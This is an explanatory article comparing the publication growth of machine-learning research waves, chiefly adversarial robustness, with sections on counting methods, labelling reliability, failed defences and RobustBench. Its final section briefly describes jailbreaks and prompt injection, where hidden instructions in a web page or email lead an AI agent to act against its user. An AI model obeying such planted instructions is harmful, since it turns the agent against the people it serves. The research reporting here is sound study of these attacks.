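# Publication lifecycles of machine-learning research waves and what they predict for preference alignment

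## The four research waves and how their growth is measured

A research wave is a surge of papers on one problem, with its own vocabulary, benchmarks and venues. Since 2014, there have been several waves with a safety or social purpose in machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn from data. Three were about adversarial robustness, fairness and explainability. A fourth, on training language models from human preferences, followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers comparing these waves usually start by counting papers, and their results depend on which papers they include, how they sort them into topics, and what total they divide the counts by.

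### The problems behind the four waves

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct outputs when someone alters its inputs to mislead it. The wave goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which Christian Szegedy and colleagues posted in December 2013. They made image classifiers give wrong answers by changing pictures so slightly that a person would see no difference. About a year later, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a fast method for producing such pictures, which made the experiment easy to repeat. The work bears on safety because a car that reads road signs, or a filter that screens for malware, may face people who want it to fail. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines AI safety research as work on making systems do their job in real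 conditions with few harmful side effects, and it lists adversarial inputs as a qualifying topic.

Fairness research measures and tries to reduce unequal treatment of people or groups by algorithms. Computer scientists had worked on the problem for years before it reached a wide public in May 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Whether fairness is a safety matter is disputed. ETO counts unwanted bias as a safety problem because the designers of a credit-scoring system presumably do not intend it to discriminate illegally, so a system that does is not working as intended. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) classify most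 fairness papers as ethics because AI companies' risk frameworks draw the line between safety and ethics there, but they argue that the line is wrong.

Explainability (often abbreviated XAI) covers methods that give people reasons for a model's output. Two events in 2016 gave it momentum. The American defence research agency DARPA announced a funding programme for explainable AI, and Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published LIME, a technique for explaining single predictions of any classifier. The case for calling it safety work was that a doctor or engineer who cannot see why a model gave an answer has trouble knowing when to overrule it. Mechanistic interpretability, a later branch, instead aims to identify the internal computations that produce a network's outputs, whether or not they would make sense to a patient or a loan applicant.

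Preference alignment means training a model on judgements of which of its outputs are better. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained game-playing programs and simulated robots from people's choices between short video clips. They wanted a way to convey goals that nobody could write as a formula, because a system that pursues a badly specified goal can do harm while scoring well. In the version for language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to human comparisons and then train the language model to score well on it. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT, whose success started the wave. In 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the comparisons with one loss function and no separate reward model. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) shares much of RLHF's training process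 but isn't preference alignment, because it uses a check such as a correct answer or a passed test instead of anyone's preference.

### Counts and shares

The count of a topic is the number of papers on it in a year. Its share is that number divided by all the papers in the same corpus and year. If c is the count and N the total, the share is c/N, and over any period

growth factor of the share = growth factor of the count ÷ growth factor of the total.

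A topic's paper count can grow several times over without its share increasing. A plateau is a period of several years in which the share stays roughly level, regardless of the count. A decline is relative if the share falls while the count holds steady or rises, and absolute if the count falls.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, shows how far a topic's paper count and its share of all papers can diverge. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts papers at five conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for machine learning in general, ACL for language and CVPR for computer vision. Papers on reinforcement learning rose from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025, an 8.7-fold increase, while all papers at these conferences rose 8.1-fold, from 2,445 to 19,800. The topic grew by about 31% a year and the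 conferences by about 30%. Reinforcement learning's share therefore rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%, a relative gain of about 8%. Nearly all of the 8.7-fold rise reflects the growth of the conferences, though the two end points don't show how the share changed in between.

The same corpus has examples of both relative and absolute decline. At ACL, the number of papers on neural machine translation peaked at 64 in 2019 and has been flat since 2022 while the conference kept growing, so the topic's share of papers has fallen. At CVPR, the number of papers on neural radiance fields, a way of building three-dimensional scenes from photographs, peaked at 31 in 2023 and then fell.

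The yearly totals that stand behind such shares are as follows.

| Year | Five conferences (Khanbayov and Kurban) | Ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,445 | – |
| 2018 | 3,614 | – |
| 2019 | 5,438 | – |
| 2020 | 6,389 | 6,946 |
| 2021 | 7,875 | 8,302 |
| 2022 | 8,733 | 8,633 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 10,736 |
| 2024 | 14,399 | 14,513 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 20,160 |

Between 2024 and 2025 the five-conference total grew by nearly 38%, so a topic with 30% more papers in 2025 lost share that year.

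A topic's share of papers pooled across conferences also depends on how fast each conference grows. When a conference where the topic is common outgrows one where it is rare, the pooled share rises even if the topic's share within each conference stays the same. ICLR grew from 8% of the five-conference total in 2017 to 19% in 2025, while CVPR fell from 32% to 14%. Reinforcement learning made up about 9% of ICLR papers and 10% of NeurIPS papers in 2025, but only about 3% across the other three conferences. The change in conference sizes may therefore explain part of the small rise in reinforcement learning's pooled share, from 5.6% to 6.1%.

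### Which papers the datasets hold

Besides these two conference corpora, three datasets follow research topics over several years. *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that summarises and labels preprints popular with users of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents SciTraj, a citation corpus for three fields. ETO's Research Almanac is a public dashboard that draws on a merged collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles.

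| Dataset | Size and years | Which papers get in | How they get a topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanbayov and Kurban | 80,814 papers, 2017–2025 | Accepted main-track papers at five conferences | Software picks keywords |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers, 2020–2025 | Accepted main-track papers at ten conferences | Language models read title and abstract |
| Paper Espresso (Du and colleagues) | 13,388 papers, May 2023 – April 2026 | Preprints that Hugging Face users pick | A language model writes free-form labels |
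| SciTraj (Muntakim and colleagues) | 32,559 papers, 2015–2024 | A sample of about 1,500 per field and year | Software groups similar abstracts |
| Research Almanac (ETO) | English-language articles, 2019–2024 | Journals, conferences and preprint servers | Trained classifiers and text similarity |

The two conference corpora start from full lists of accepted papers, so outsiders can check their totals. Both contain 5,286 NeurIPS papers for 2025, close to the 5,290 reported in NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Their ACL totals differ widely in every year from 2020 on. For 2025, Khanbayov and Kurban have 4,547 papers and Silva and Oduro have 1,698. Both pairs of authors say they left out workshop papers and Findings, ACL's companion series for papers that miss the main programme, but the larger total probably includes some papers from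 outside the main track.

In the reinforcement-learning example, using 1,698 ACL papers instead of 4,547 lowers the 2025 total to 16,951 and raises the topic's share to as much as 7.1%, depending on how many of the removed papers dealt with reinforcement learning. The rise in share is still modest compared with the 8.7-fold rise in count. But for a topic whose share moved by half a percentage point, the choice of ACL total could determine whether it seems to have grown or shrunk.

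Neither conference corpus reaches back to the start of the adversarial-robustness wave, and both leave out workshops, where new topics often appear first. SciTraj begins in 2015, but it can't be used to measure absolute growth because its compilers aimed for about 1,500 papers in each field and year, however many the field published. For machine learning, they used NeurIPS alone. Muntakim and colleagues compare each topic's papers in 2022–2024 with its papers in 2019–2021 and describe some machine-learning topics as declining in absolute count. Because the sample size is fixed, a drop in sampled papers shows only a drop in share. NeurIPS accepted about 1.76 times as many papers in the later period as in the earlier one, by Khanbayov and Kurban's totals, so a topic that lost 40% of its sampled NeurIPS papers would have had about as many papers at the conference as before.

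Paper Espresso measures attention, so a topic can gain in its feed because its papers became popular with developers, even if the number written stayed the same. The feed amounts to 2–3% of the preprints on arXiv, the main preprint server, but this is a poor measure of its coverage of AI because arXiv also carries physics and mathematics. The feed's monthly intake rose from 259 papers in May 2023 to a peak of 923 in October 2025. The data begin six months after ChatGPT's release, too late to give a baseline for preference alignment. However, they show month by month which methods people were discussing, well before the papers reached conference proceedings.

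ETO's coverage is far wider. Its 2026 post *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of English-language AI research for 2019–2024, which implies a total of close to two million articles. Shares of that total are not comparable with conference shares. Silva and Oduro's narrow safety category accounted for 6.4% of papers at their ten conferences in 2025, while ETO's much broader category accounted for only about 2% of AI research in 2018–2023, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. The years differ, but so do the denominators, because ETO's total includes a large amount of applied work that isn't published at conferences like NeurIPS. *Still a drop in the bucket* also provides a second example of how count and share can differ, since safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023 but still made up about 2% of the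 field.

The Almanac leaves out articles without an English title or abstract, which makes its figures for China especially uncertain. ETO's *Documentation* warns that the two most recent years may be significantly incomplete, so a dip at the end of a series can mean that some articles have not yet been added. The country tables count an article with authors in two countries once for each, so adding up the rows overstates the world total. Merging venues can also lead to double counting. For example, NeurIPS (2026) scheduled presentations at its December conference for 88 papers that three journals had already accepted. ETO runs an automated search for such duplicates.

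### How papers get their topics

Khanbayov and Kurban use a program called KeyBERT, which ranks phrases from a paper's title and author keywords by how close they are in meaning to the document. They then merge variant spellings with a controlled vocabulary. An advantage over more opaque methods is that readers can see exactly what each label means. The merging is incomplete, because the ranking of topics still lists "large language model" separately from "large language models", and "diffusion model" separately from "diffusion models". The level of grouping matters even more. The figure of 1,202 reinforcement-learning papers in 2025, or 6.1% of the total, covers a family of labels that includes deep, offline and multi-agent reinforcement learning. The single label "reinforcement learning" has about 595 papers, or 3.0%. Khanbayov and Kurban do not report testing their labels against human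 readers.

Silva and Oduro selected papers using two versions of the DeepSeek language model, a method they tested at some length. The first version read each title and abstract and classified the paper as ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. They instructed it to keep a paper as ethics or safety when unsure, since a later step could remove a wrong inclusion but could not recover a dropped paper. This step kept 8,374 papers. The second version then judged how central the ethical or safety concern was to each paper and removed those where it was minor, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

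To check the results, the authors ran samples through Gemma, a model from a different family. Its answers matched the original ones in 98% of cases on whether to keep a paper and in 85% on centrality. The 85% overstates how reliable the centrality judgement is, because most papers pass that test and two careless judges would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by calculating (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 for keeping a paper but only 0.46 for centrality, which implies chance agreement of about 72% on centrality. Gwet's AC1, a correction that is more reliable when one answer is much more common than the other, was 0.79 for centrality.

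One of the authors read the cases on which the models disagreed. This reader agreed with the study's labels on centrality in 29 of 34 cases, but on the first screening in only 12 of 30. All 18 screening errors were papers that the study should have dropped, which the second step is meant to catch. Nobody reviewed the papers on which the models agreed, so these checks would miss any that both models got wrong. The final counts are more reliable for large changes than for small ones. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, which is well beyond any plausible labelling error, but such error could account for safety's lead over ethics in 2025, 1,282 papers to 1,213.

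ETO trained its safety classifier on 2,806 articles that staff had labelled by hand, plus 15,000 unlabelled ones to which it applied rules of thumb. When other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the hand-labelled articles, they agreed with the first label only 75% of the time. The classifier has a precision of 73%, meaning that about 27 of every 100 articles it tags are not about safety, and a recall of 80%, meaning that it misses about 20 of every 100 safety articles. These errors partly cancel in a total. If the rates hold throughout, ETO's estimate of 45,000 safety articles for 2018–2023 corresponds to about 41,000 real ones. The classifier may also favour recent work, which would distort trends, because some of the rules used publication year as a clue. For many narrower topics, ETO compares an article's text with Wikipedia pages on each subject and generally counts the article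 under its three best matches, a liberal standard that raises the counts.

The labels in the remaining two datasets are looser still. SciTraj's topics are 30 groups of similar abstracts spread over three fields, so one group can blend several lines of research. Its human annotators checked the links between papers but not the topics. In Paper Espresso, Google's Gemini model writes two or three free-form labels per paper and merges them each month into about 20 clusters, so a cluster may change slightly in meaning from month to month. Reinforcement learning appears on 1,268 papers, or 9.5% of the total, but Du and colleagues trace a topic's rise and fall as a share of all labels assigned. Because each paper has about three labels, reinforcement learning's share by that measure is only about 3%.

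### Changing words and moving boundaries

Keyword counts can misrepresent a topic's growth because researchers change the terms they use for it. ETO's *New features* calls keyword searches brittle for this reason. At ACL, the label "pre-trained language models" peaked in 2021 and then faded as "large language models" took over. A chart of the older label alone would show an absolute decline even though the research continued. The choice of phrase also affects how large a topic appears at any one time. In 2025 Khanbayov and Kurban found about 1,296 papers under the label "large language models" and 3,720 with a keyword that contained "language model". They also note that ACL papers tend to be labeled by task and ICML papers by method.

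This can affect all four waves. A paper on explaining predictions may use "explainable", "interpretable" or "XAI". A paper on DPO may never mention reinforcement learning, although it belongs to the same wave as RLHF. The opposite error arises when one word has several meanings. "Alignment" can refer to human values or to lining up two medical images, and "bias" can be social or statistical. "Robustness", one of the ten highest-ranked topics in Khanbayov and Kurban's corpus, can mean resistance to an attacker or to ordinary noise.

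A model that reads the abstract can tell such meanings apart. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* tested ways to find AI papers in general and found that a classifier trained on expert labels did much better than the alternatives. But someone has to write the definitions a classifier uses, a problem that Silva and Oduro's rules show unusually clearly. Adversarial robustness counts as reliability when the system is a narrow vision model and as safety when it is a language model or an agent. Interpretability counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models reason, and explanation counts as ethics if it is meant for the people a decision affects. Social bias in a language model normally counts as ethics but counts as safety in a paper mainly about red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults.

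Such rules have a large effect. Silva and Oduro compared their first-stage labels with those that Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had given to 4,317 of the same papers in *Mind the Gap!* (2026). The two classifications agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety, Silva and Oduro's screening put only 27% in safety, 31% in reliability, 32% in general machine learning and 10% in ethics. Of 344 papers on explainability, it put 45% in reliability and split the rest almost evenly among the other three classes.

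Fixed rules can even produce growth on their own. If researchers who used to attack image classifiers start attacking chatbots, Silva and Oduro's rules count their new papers as safety instead of reliability, and the safety share rises although nobody has taken up a new problem. The narrow definition is well justified because it matches the one that governs companies' decisions, but it means that the safety curve combines new research with old research on new systems. A similar shift could affect preference alignment, since papers by researchers who move from human comparisons to verifiable rewards still count towards reinforcement learning but drop out of preference alignment.

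### Growth in paper-writing itself

Paper totals used to grow more slowly. *Topic Space Trajectories* (Schaefermeier, Stumme and Hanika, 2020) cites at least 5,000 papers at major machine-learning conferences and journals in 2018, more than twice the number in 2008. Output at Khanbayov and Kurban's five conferences more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025 and accepted 24.5% of them, about the same rate as in earlier years. As long as the acceptance rate holds steady, accepted papers rise in proportion to submissions, and anything that makes papers easier to write raises the counts for every topic.

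Submissions for 2026 conferences have stayed very high. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum post (root, 2025), put the number for ICLR 2026 at 19,797, more than five times the number of papers ICLR accepted the year before. Submission figures from different sources do not always match. *nips statistics*, on the statistics site Paper Copilot, includes withdrawn papers and papers rejected without review, while the NeurIPS figure covers only valid submissions.

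Some of this growth now comes from AI-assisted writing, though how much is hard to say. The best figure for 2026 covers a small part of one conference, the NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view about the field. The organisers allowed AI tools in the underlying research but required humans to write the paper itself, with AI limited to copy-editing and similar changes. According to a NeurIPS post, they decided to request evidence of substantial human engagement for 123 submissions, 12.7% of the track, which implies about 970 submissions in total. Authors who could not supply it risked rejection without review. The 12.7% measures how many papers the organisers doubted, not how many an AI wrote, and the rate may be different for experimental papers. Lighter help is harder to count and is probably far more common. Silva and Oduro, for instance, disclose that they used Anthropic's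 Claude Opus 5.5 to find related work, proofread and revise some of their text.

If AI help raised output by the same proportion in every topic, it would increase counts but leave shares unchanged, which is another reason to prefer shares. But the help is unlikely to be spread so evenly. A study that runs existing models on an existing benchmark is easier to automate than one that needs a robot or a panel of human judges, so topics with many studies of the easier kind could gain share without attracting more researchers. Preference alignment has both kinds, since some groups collect new human comparisons and others reuse public sets of them. AI help therefore adds an uncertainty to shares from the last two or three years that the 2018 shares don't have.

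## Adversarial robustness: growth that moved between countries and then to language models

Most of the adversarial-robustness wave happened before AI tools could help much with writing papers, so its paper counts up to about 2022 are easier to interpret than those of later waves. Researchers also defined their problem unusually precisely, which makes it possible to compare the number of papers with the progress they made.

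### From spam filters to image classifiers

People attacked machine-learning systems well before Szegedy and colleagues' work on altered images. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026) trace the subject to the mid-2000s, when researchers found that slight edits could get a spam message past a filter. In 2007, machine-learning and security researchers met at a workshop on the topic at the conference now called NeurIPS. Tekeste and colleagues consider it a widespread misconception that the field began in 2014.

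The experiments of 2013 and 2014 drew so much more attention because they concerned the systems that everyone was adopting. Deep neural networks had just become the best image classifiers available, and they failed on changes that people could not see. Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation: networks respond to small changes in an almost linear way, so tiny shifts in thousands of pixels add up. For a linear function with weights w₁ to wₙ, changing every input by at most ε can move the output by as much as

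ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

This sum grows with the number of inputs, even when ε is too small for anyone to notice. Over the next few years, researchers found similar weaknesses in systems for speech, text and malware detection, and in cameras pointed at physical objects.

### A problem with exact rules

Most papers of the wave share one threat model, meaning a set of assumptions about what the attacker can do. Take an image x with correct label y, and a classifier f. The attacker adds a change δ and succeeds if

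f(x + δ) ≠ y, where ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The expression ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. With p = ∞, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value. With p = 2, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the field that later appeared at ICML 2026, gives 8/255 as an example of the usual limit. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range.

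A model's robust accuracy is the percentage of test images it still classifies correctly when the attacker may choose any permitted δ. Nobody can try every δ, so researchers usually report accuracy under the attacks they ran. The true figure can be lower, so a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is.

The best-known defence is adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an early version, and in 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave it the form that became standard:

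minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and L for the loss, a number that is larger when the answer is more wrong. For each training image, the program searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that altered image and repeats this with the next batch. The search multiplies the computation needed for training, and the resulting model is usually somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

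These rules made the field easy to enter. A research group needed a public set of images, a modest computer and an attack or defence that scored better than the last one. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision (2021)* found more than 400 papers on the subject at six leading vision and machine-learning conferences in three years, and described the field as more active than ever.

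### Where the growth took place

The term "adversarial machine learning" usually covers attacks on training data and privacy as well as adversarial robustness. ETO's page on the topic gives the following figures for the ten countries with the most articles, ordered here by growth.

| Country | Growth, 2019–2024 | Articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Share of world articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
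| India | +395% | 3,848 | 11.7 | 12% |
| Singapore | +119% | 641 | 44.9 | 2% |
| China | +105% | 8,984 | 25.9 | 27% |
| Australia | +89% | 1,013 | 39.8 | 3% |
| South Korea | +64% | 930 | 25.5 | 3% |
| Canada | +42% | 867 | 26.7 | 3% |
| United Kingdom | +23% | 1,405 | 35.0 | 4% |
| Japan | +12% | 710 | 20.7 | 2% |
| United States | −9% | 6,064 | 43.3 | 18% |
| Germany | −13% | 905 | 30.6 | 3% |

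The shares imply a world total of about 33,000 articles over the six years. A single worldwide curve would hide the declines in the United States and Germany, because the increases in China and India were far larger.

If each country's output had changed by a constant number of articles per year, ETO's totals and growth rates would put the United States at about 1,060 articles in 2019 and 960 in 2024, China at about 980 and 2,010, and India at about 220 and 1,070. The three countries' combined output would have grown by nearly 80%, while the United States fell from first place to third. The real changes were surely less even. For example, American output could have risen until 2021 or 2022 and then fallen, with the same overall growth figure.

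Part of the American decline could come from missing data, since the Almanac's latest years may be incomplete. But missing records should affect related subjects too. ETO reports that cybersecurity as a whole grew 1% in the United States, 40% in China and 87% in India over the same period. Adversarial machine learning therefore did somewhat worse than cybersecurity in the United States and much better in China and India. Incomplete records would not explain this pattern unless they affected the two subjects differently.

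The Chinese total of 8,984 undercounts Chinese research on the subject, because Chinese policies have made it hard for ETO to obtain data on work in Chinese. If Chinese authors also moved from Chinese-language journals to English-language ones during these years, some of the 105% growth would come from that switch rather than from more research. Still, Chinese institutions clearly play a leading role. Nine of the ten organisations with the most articles are Chinese, and the tenth is Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

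The United States does better on citations than on article counts. Its articles average 43.3 citations, against 25.9 for China's and 11.7 for India's. It accounts for 18% of all articles but 26% of ETO's highly cited set, which is about a tenth of the total. India accounts for 12% of all articles and 5% of the highly cited ones. Some of this difference arises because India's articles are newer on average and have had less time to gather citations. Even so, India, whose article count rose fastest, contributed much less to the work that others built on than its count suggests.

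It is less clear why American and German output fell. Researchers may have moved to other problems, or they may have turned to attacks on language models and stopped using the older vocabulary, in which case a classifier could miss papers that belong to the same line of work. The country totals do not show which explanation is correct.

### Looking for a peak

The most complete record of the wave is a list of papers on adversarial examples that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept for years. It had more than 1,000 papers according to Carlini (2018), a reading-list page last updated in November 2019. When he stopped updating the list in September 2025, it had 13,697, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda, in Tokyo, has continued it with a classifier trained on the original entries, and Waseda University lists another 2,806 papers from 15 September 2025 to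 1 September 2026.

These totals imply an average of at most 2,200 new papers a year between late 2019 and September 2025, and a rate of about 2,900 a year since. The two periods are not fully comparable, because Waseda includes any paper its classifier scores at 40% or higher. The lower-scoring entries for August 2026 include a benchmark for detecting AI-written text in Indian languages, which is only loosely related to adversarial robustness. Three totals also can't show when publication peaked, since they would not reveal a spike in 2023 and a dip in 2024. But they make an absolute decline over the whole period very unlikely.

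If the list is a fair guide to conference papers, papers on adversarial examples grew in number but fell as a share of conference papers. The recent rate on the list is about 1.3 times its earlier average, while the five large conferences published about 1.7 times as many papers in 2025 as in an average year between 2020 and 2025.

Counts by Khanbayov and Kurban give this some support. They found "modest and variable" growth in papers labelled "robustness", some of which involve no attacker, and concluded that the topic had been diluted as the conferences grew. Their trend score for the label is 0.00, but the score is relative to the fastest-growing topic and doesn't mean that the number of papers stayed flat. They divide a topic's recent papers by its papers in 2017–2021 and rescale the result so that the fastest-growing topic gets 1. That topic, large language models, had a ratio of about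 300, so a topic that doubled or tripled ends up close to zero. Reinforcement learning also scores 0.00, despite growing 8.7-fold. The score therefore shows little more than that robustness did not surge as language models did.

One small branch has a clearer turning point. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews attacks on models that use tables of data, such as credit records. The number of papers on this topic rose from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off. The review covers only 53 publications across 46 venues, so a few papers more or less would change the curve, and a level count in a small niche is weak evidence about the field as a whole. It does illustrate how much share a topic can lose by levelling off, since one that stayed at its 2021 count would have lost about 60% of its share of the five conferences by 2025.

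In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) used a much larger sample, sorting 1,162 papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security into attacks and defences. The number of papers in both groups falls after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to the time it takes to write and publish a review. Recent papers have had less chance to be cited, so the drop is probably not a real decline.

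### Defences that failed

Progress on the original problem was much slower than the growth in papers. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted by the ICLR conference that year. Seven depended on a flaw in their testing, and the three researchers broke six of these completely and one in part.

The flaw was easy to miss because a defence could stop standard attacks from finding harmful inputs without removing those inputs. These attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the pixels change, and they can fail when a defence makes the gradient jagged, random or zero. Madry's form of adversarial training held up, but Carlini recalls in *Are Adversarial Example Defenses Improving?* that most of the 2018 defences only made the search harder, and that slight modifications to standard attacks were enough to break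 them.

Carlini and other researchers responded in 2019 with *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences. Its main requirement was adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence. The advice was slow to take effect. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke 13 more defences from leading conferences, even though many of the researchers who built them had tried to follow the advice.

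Zhang attributes such failures partly to what each kind of paper has to prove. An attack needs to work only once, on one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to withstand every attack that someone may later invent, without making the model much slower or less accurate. Attacks are therefore easier to publish, and the reviews in Zhang's sample cite 644 of them against 518 defences, or 1.24 to 1. The ratio varies widely by community. Among the cited papers, attacks outnumber defences by about 2 to 3.5 to 1 at four major security conferences and by 4.6 to 1 at the vision conference CVPR, while NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR all have slightly more defences. The 2021 vision survey, which searched conferences directly, found the same split, with 74% of the papers at machine-learning conferences mainly about defence, compared with 40% at vision conferences.

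These ratios depend on which reviews Zhang chose, since a review of one type of attack naturally cites more attacks than defences. One review cites 34 attacks for every defence. Companies may also use defences that they never publish. Zhang considers the objection that a young field needs more attacks until it understands its weaknesses. That objection is reasonable for new systems such as AI agents, but less so for image classifiers, which researchers have been attacking since 2013.

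### Slow progress on a fixed test

In 2020, Francesco Croce and colleagues started RobustBench, a public ranking that made it harder for weak tests to inflate results. They run the same set of strong attacks on every model and ask for more specific attacks where that set may not be enough. The best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, and limits the change to each pixel to 8/255 of its range. An ordinary classifier gets about 95% of the unaltered pictures right and close to 0% of the altered ones.

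On this test, the robust accuracy of the best models developed roughly as follows.

| Year of the model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2017 (Madry's adversarial training) | 44% |
| 2020 | 66% |
| 2023 | 71% |
| 2024 | 75% |

The gain was 22 percentage points in the first three years and 9 in the next four. All the later models still rely on adversarial training. Much of the improvement came from larger networks and more training images, including millions that other AI models generated, so it needed far more computing power.

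A perfect score may be impossible, because some changes within the limit make a tiny picture ambiguous. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues estimated from the trend that further scaling would level off at around 90%, and people also classified only about 90% of the altered pictures correctly. The best models of 2024 had closed about five-sixths of the gap between an undefended classifier and a person. This progress was limited to pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and one type of change. A model trained to withstand small changes to every pixel can still fail when someone rotates the picture or puts a sticker on the object.

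Certified defences take a different route and give a mathematical guarantee, so no later attack within the stated limit can break them. A widely used method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to an input many times and returns the class that the model chooses most often. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that this answer cannot change as long as the Euclidean length of the attacker's change is below

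R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)].

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most frequent class, p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the second most frequent class, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is about 0.64. More noise widens the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise, which lowers p₁. The estimate takes thousands of runs for each input and holds with a chosen statistical confidence. According to a review that Zhang cites, methods with meaningful guarantees for small models often do not carry over well to larger ones.

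Supporters of this work value it for ending the cycle of broken defences. Its guarantee is narrow but permanent, whereas a high RobustBench score lasts only until someone finds a better attack.

### Whether the rules matched real threats

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that most defence papers studied an abstract game unconnected to any specific security concern. Even a complete defence against invisible changes might have prevented little harm, because real attackers seldom need their changes to be invisible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and a spammer can write an entirely new message. An attacker who may choose any input will also look for ordinary mistakes, which every classifier makes. Gilmer and colleagues therefore asked researchers to state who the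 attacker was, what that person wanted and what they could change.

People who built commercial systems seem to have had similar doubts. *Ares* (2022), which presents a simulator for attack and defence, cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but few had tools to deal with them. One response was that the subject "looks futuristic". *Ares* partly blames the usual threat model. Companies also published little in this field. The ten with the most articles in ETO's data have 836 between them, at most 2.5% of the world total, although a company can protect its products without publishing.

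One of several replies to this criticism was that robustness to small changes is necessary, even if it isn't sufficient, because a model that fails on changes nobody can see is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. The restriction also let researchers compare methods, which a realistic but vague threat would not. Rando and colleagues accept both points.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* gives a reason to study robustness that doesn't depend on attackers. Classifiers that outperform people on ordinary images can fall to random guessing on altered ones, which suggests that they reach their answers very differently from people. Robustness is therefore a measure of progress separate from accuracy, and is useful to anyone who wants to know how a system behaves in the worst case.

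This reply is a convincing case for the science, but it makes the connection to preventing harm less direct. Tekeste and colleagues similarly treat robustness as a property of a model and safety as a property of the whole system in use. A car with a fragile camera model may be safe if it also has radar and a map, and a robust camera model doesn't rule out other dangers.

### The second life in language models

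After ChatGPT's release, the field had attackers who were easy to identify. Within weeks, users were sharing jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection came later. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email so that an AI agent reading it acts against its user. Both are adversarial inputs in the older research's sense of the term, and many of the same people began to work on them.

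Silva and Oduro's conference data show how large this second phase has become. Of the 2,182 safety papers they found for 2020–2025, 422 were mainly about red-teaming and 127 about adversarial robustness, together a quarter of the total. The 127 exclude the older wave's work on narrow vision models, so for language models and agents, attacking or probing models was more than three times as common a topic as making them robust. Adding the 124 papers on safeguards, another defensive category, brings the defensive total to 251, still fewer than the 422 on red-teaming. Silva and Oduro also report that safety research as a whole shifted over the period from understanding models towards attacking and constraining them.

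The proceedings of a workshop on trustworthy language technology provide a small set of yearly data. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) sorted all 144 papers in the proceedings by topic, and a paper could have more than one topic.

| Edition of TrustNLP | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on robustness and attacks | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

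The jump in 2023 coincided with the workshop's growth from 8 papers to 28. Robustness made up 21% of papers that year and 20% in 2026, when the workshop had 41 papers, so the topic appeared suddenly and then kept a steady share. With such small numbers, two or three papers would change this pattern.

The papers' content changed more gradually than their number. In 2023, the papers that Gupta and colleagues describe were still about altered inputs, for instance in minority languages. In 2024, one paper automated the search for attacks that lead to new kinds of harm, and another trained models to refuse malicious instructions in long documents. Gupta and colleagues describe a shift from altering inputs to constructing attacks with the model's help.

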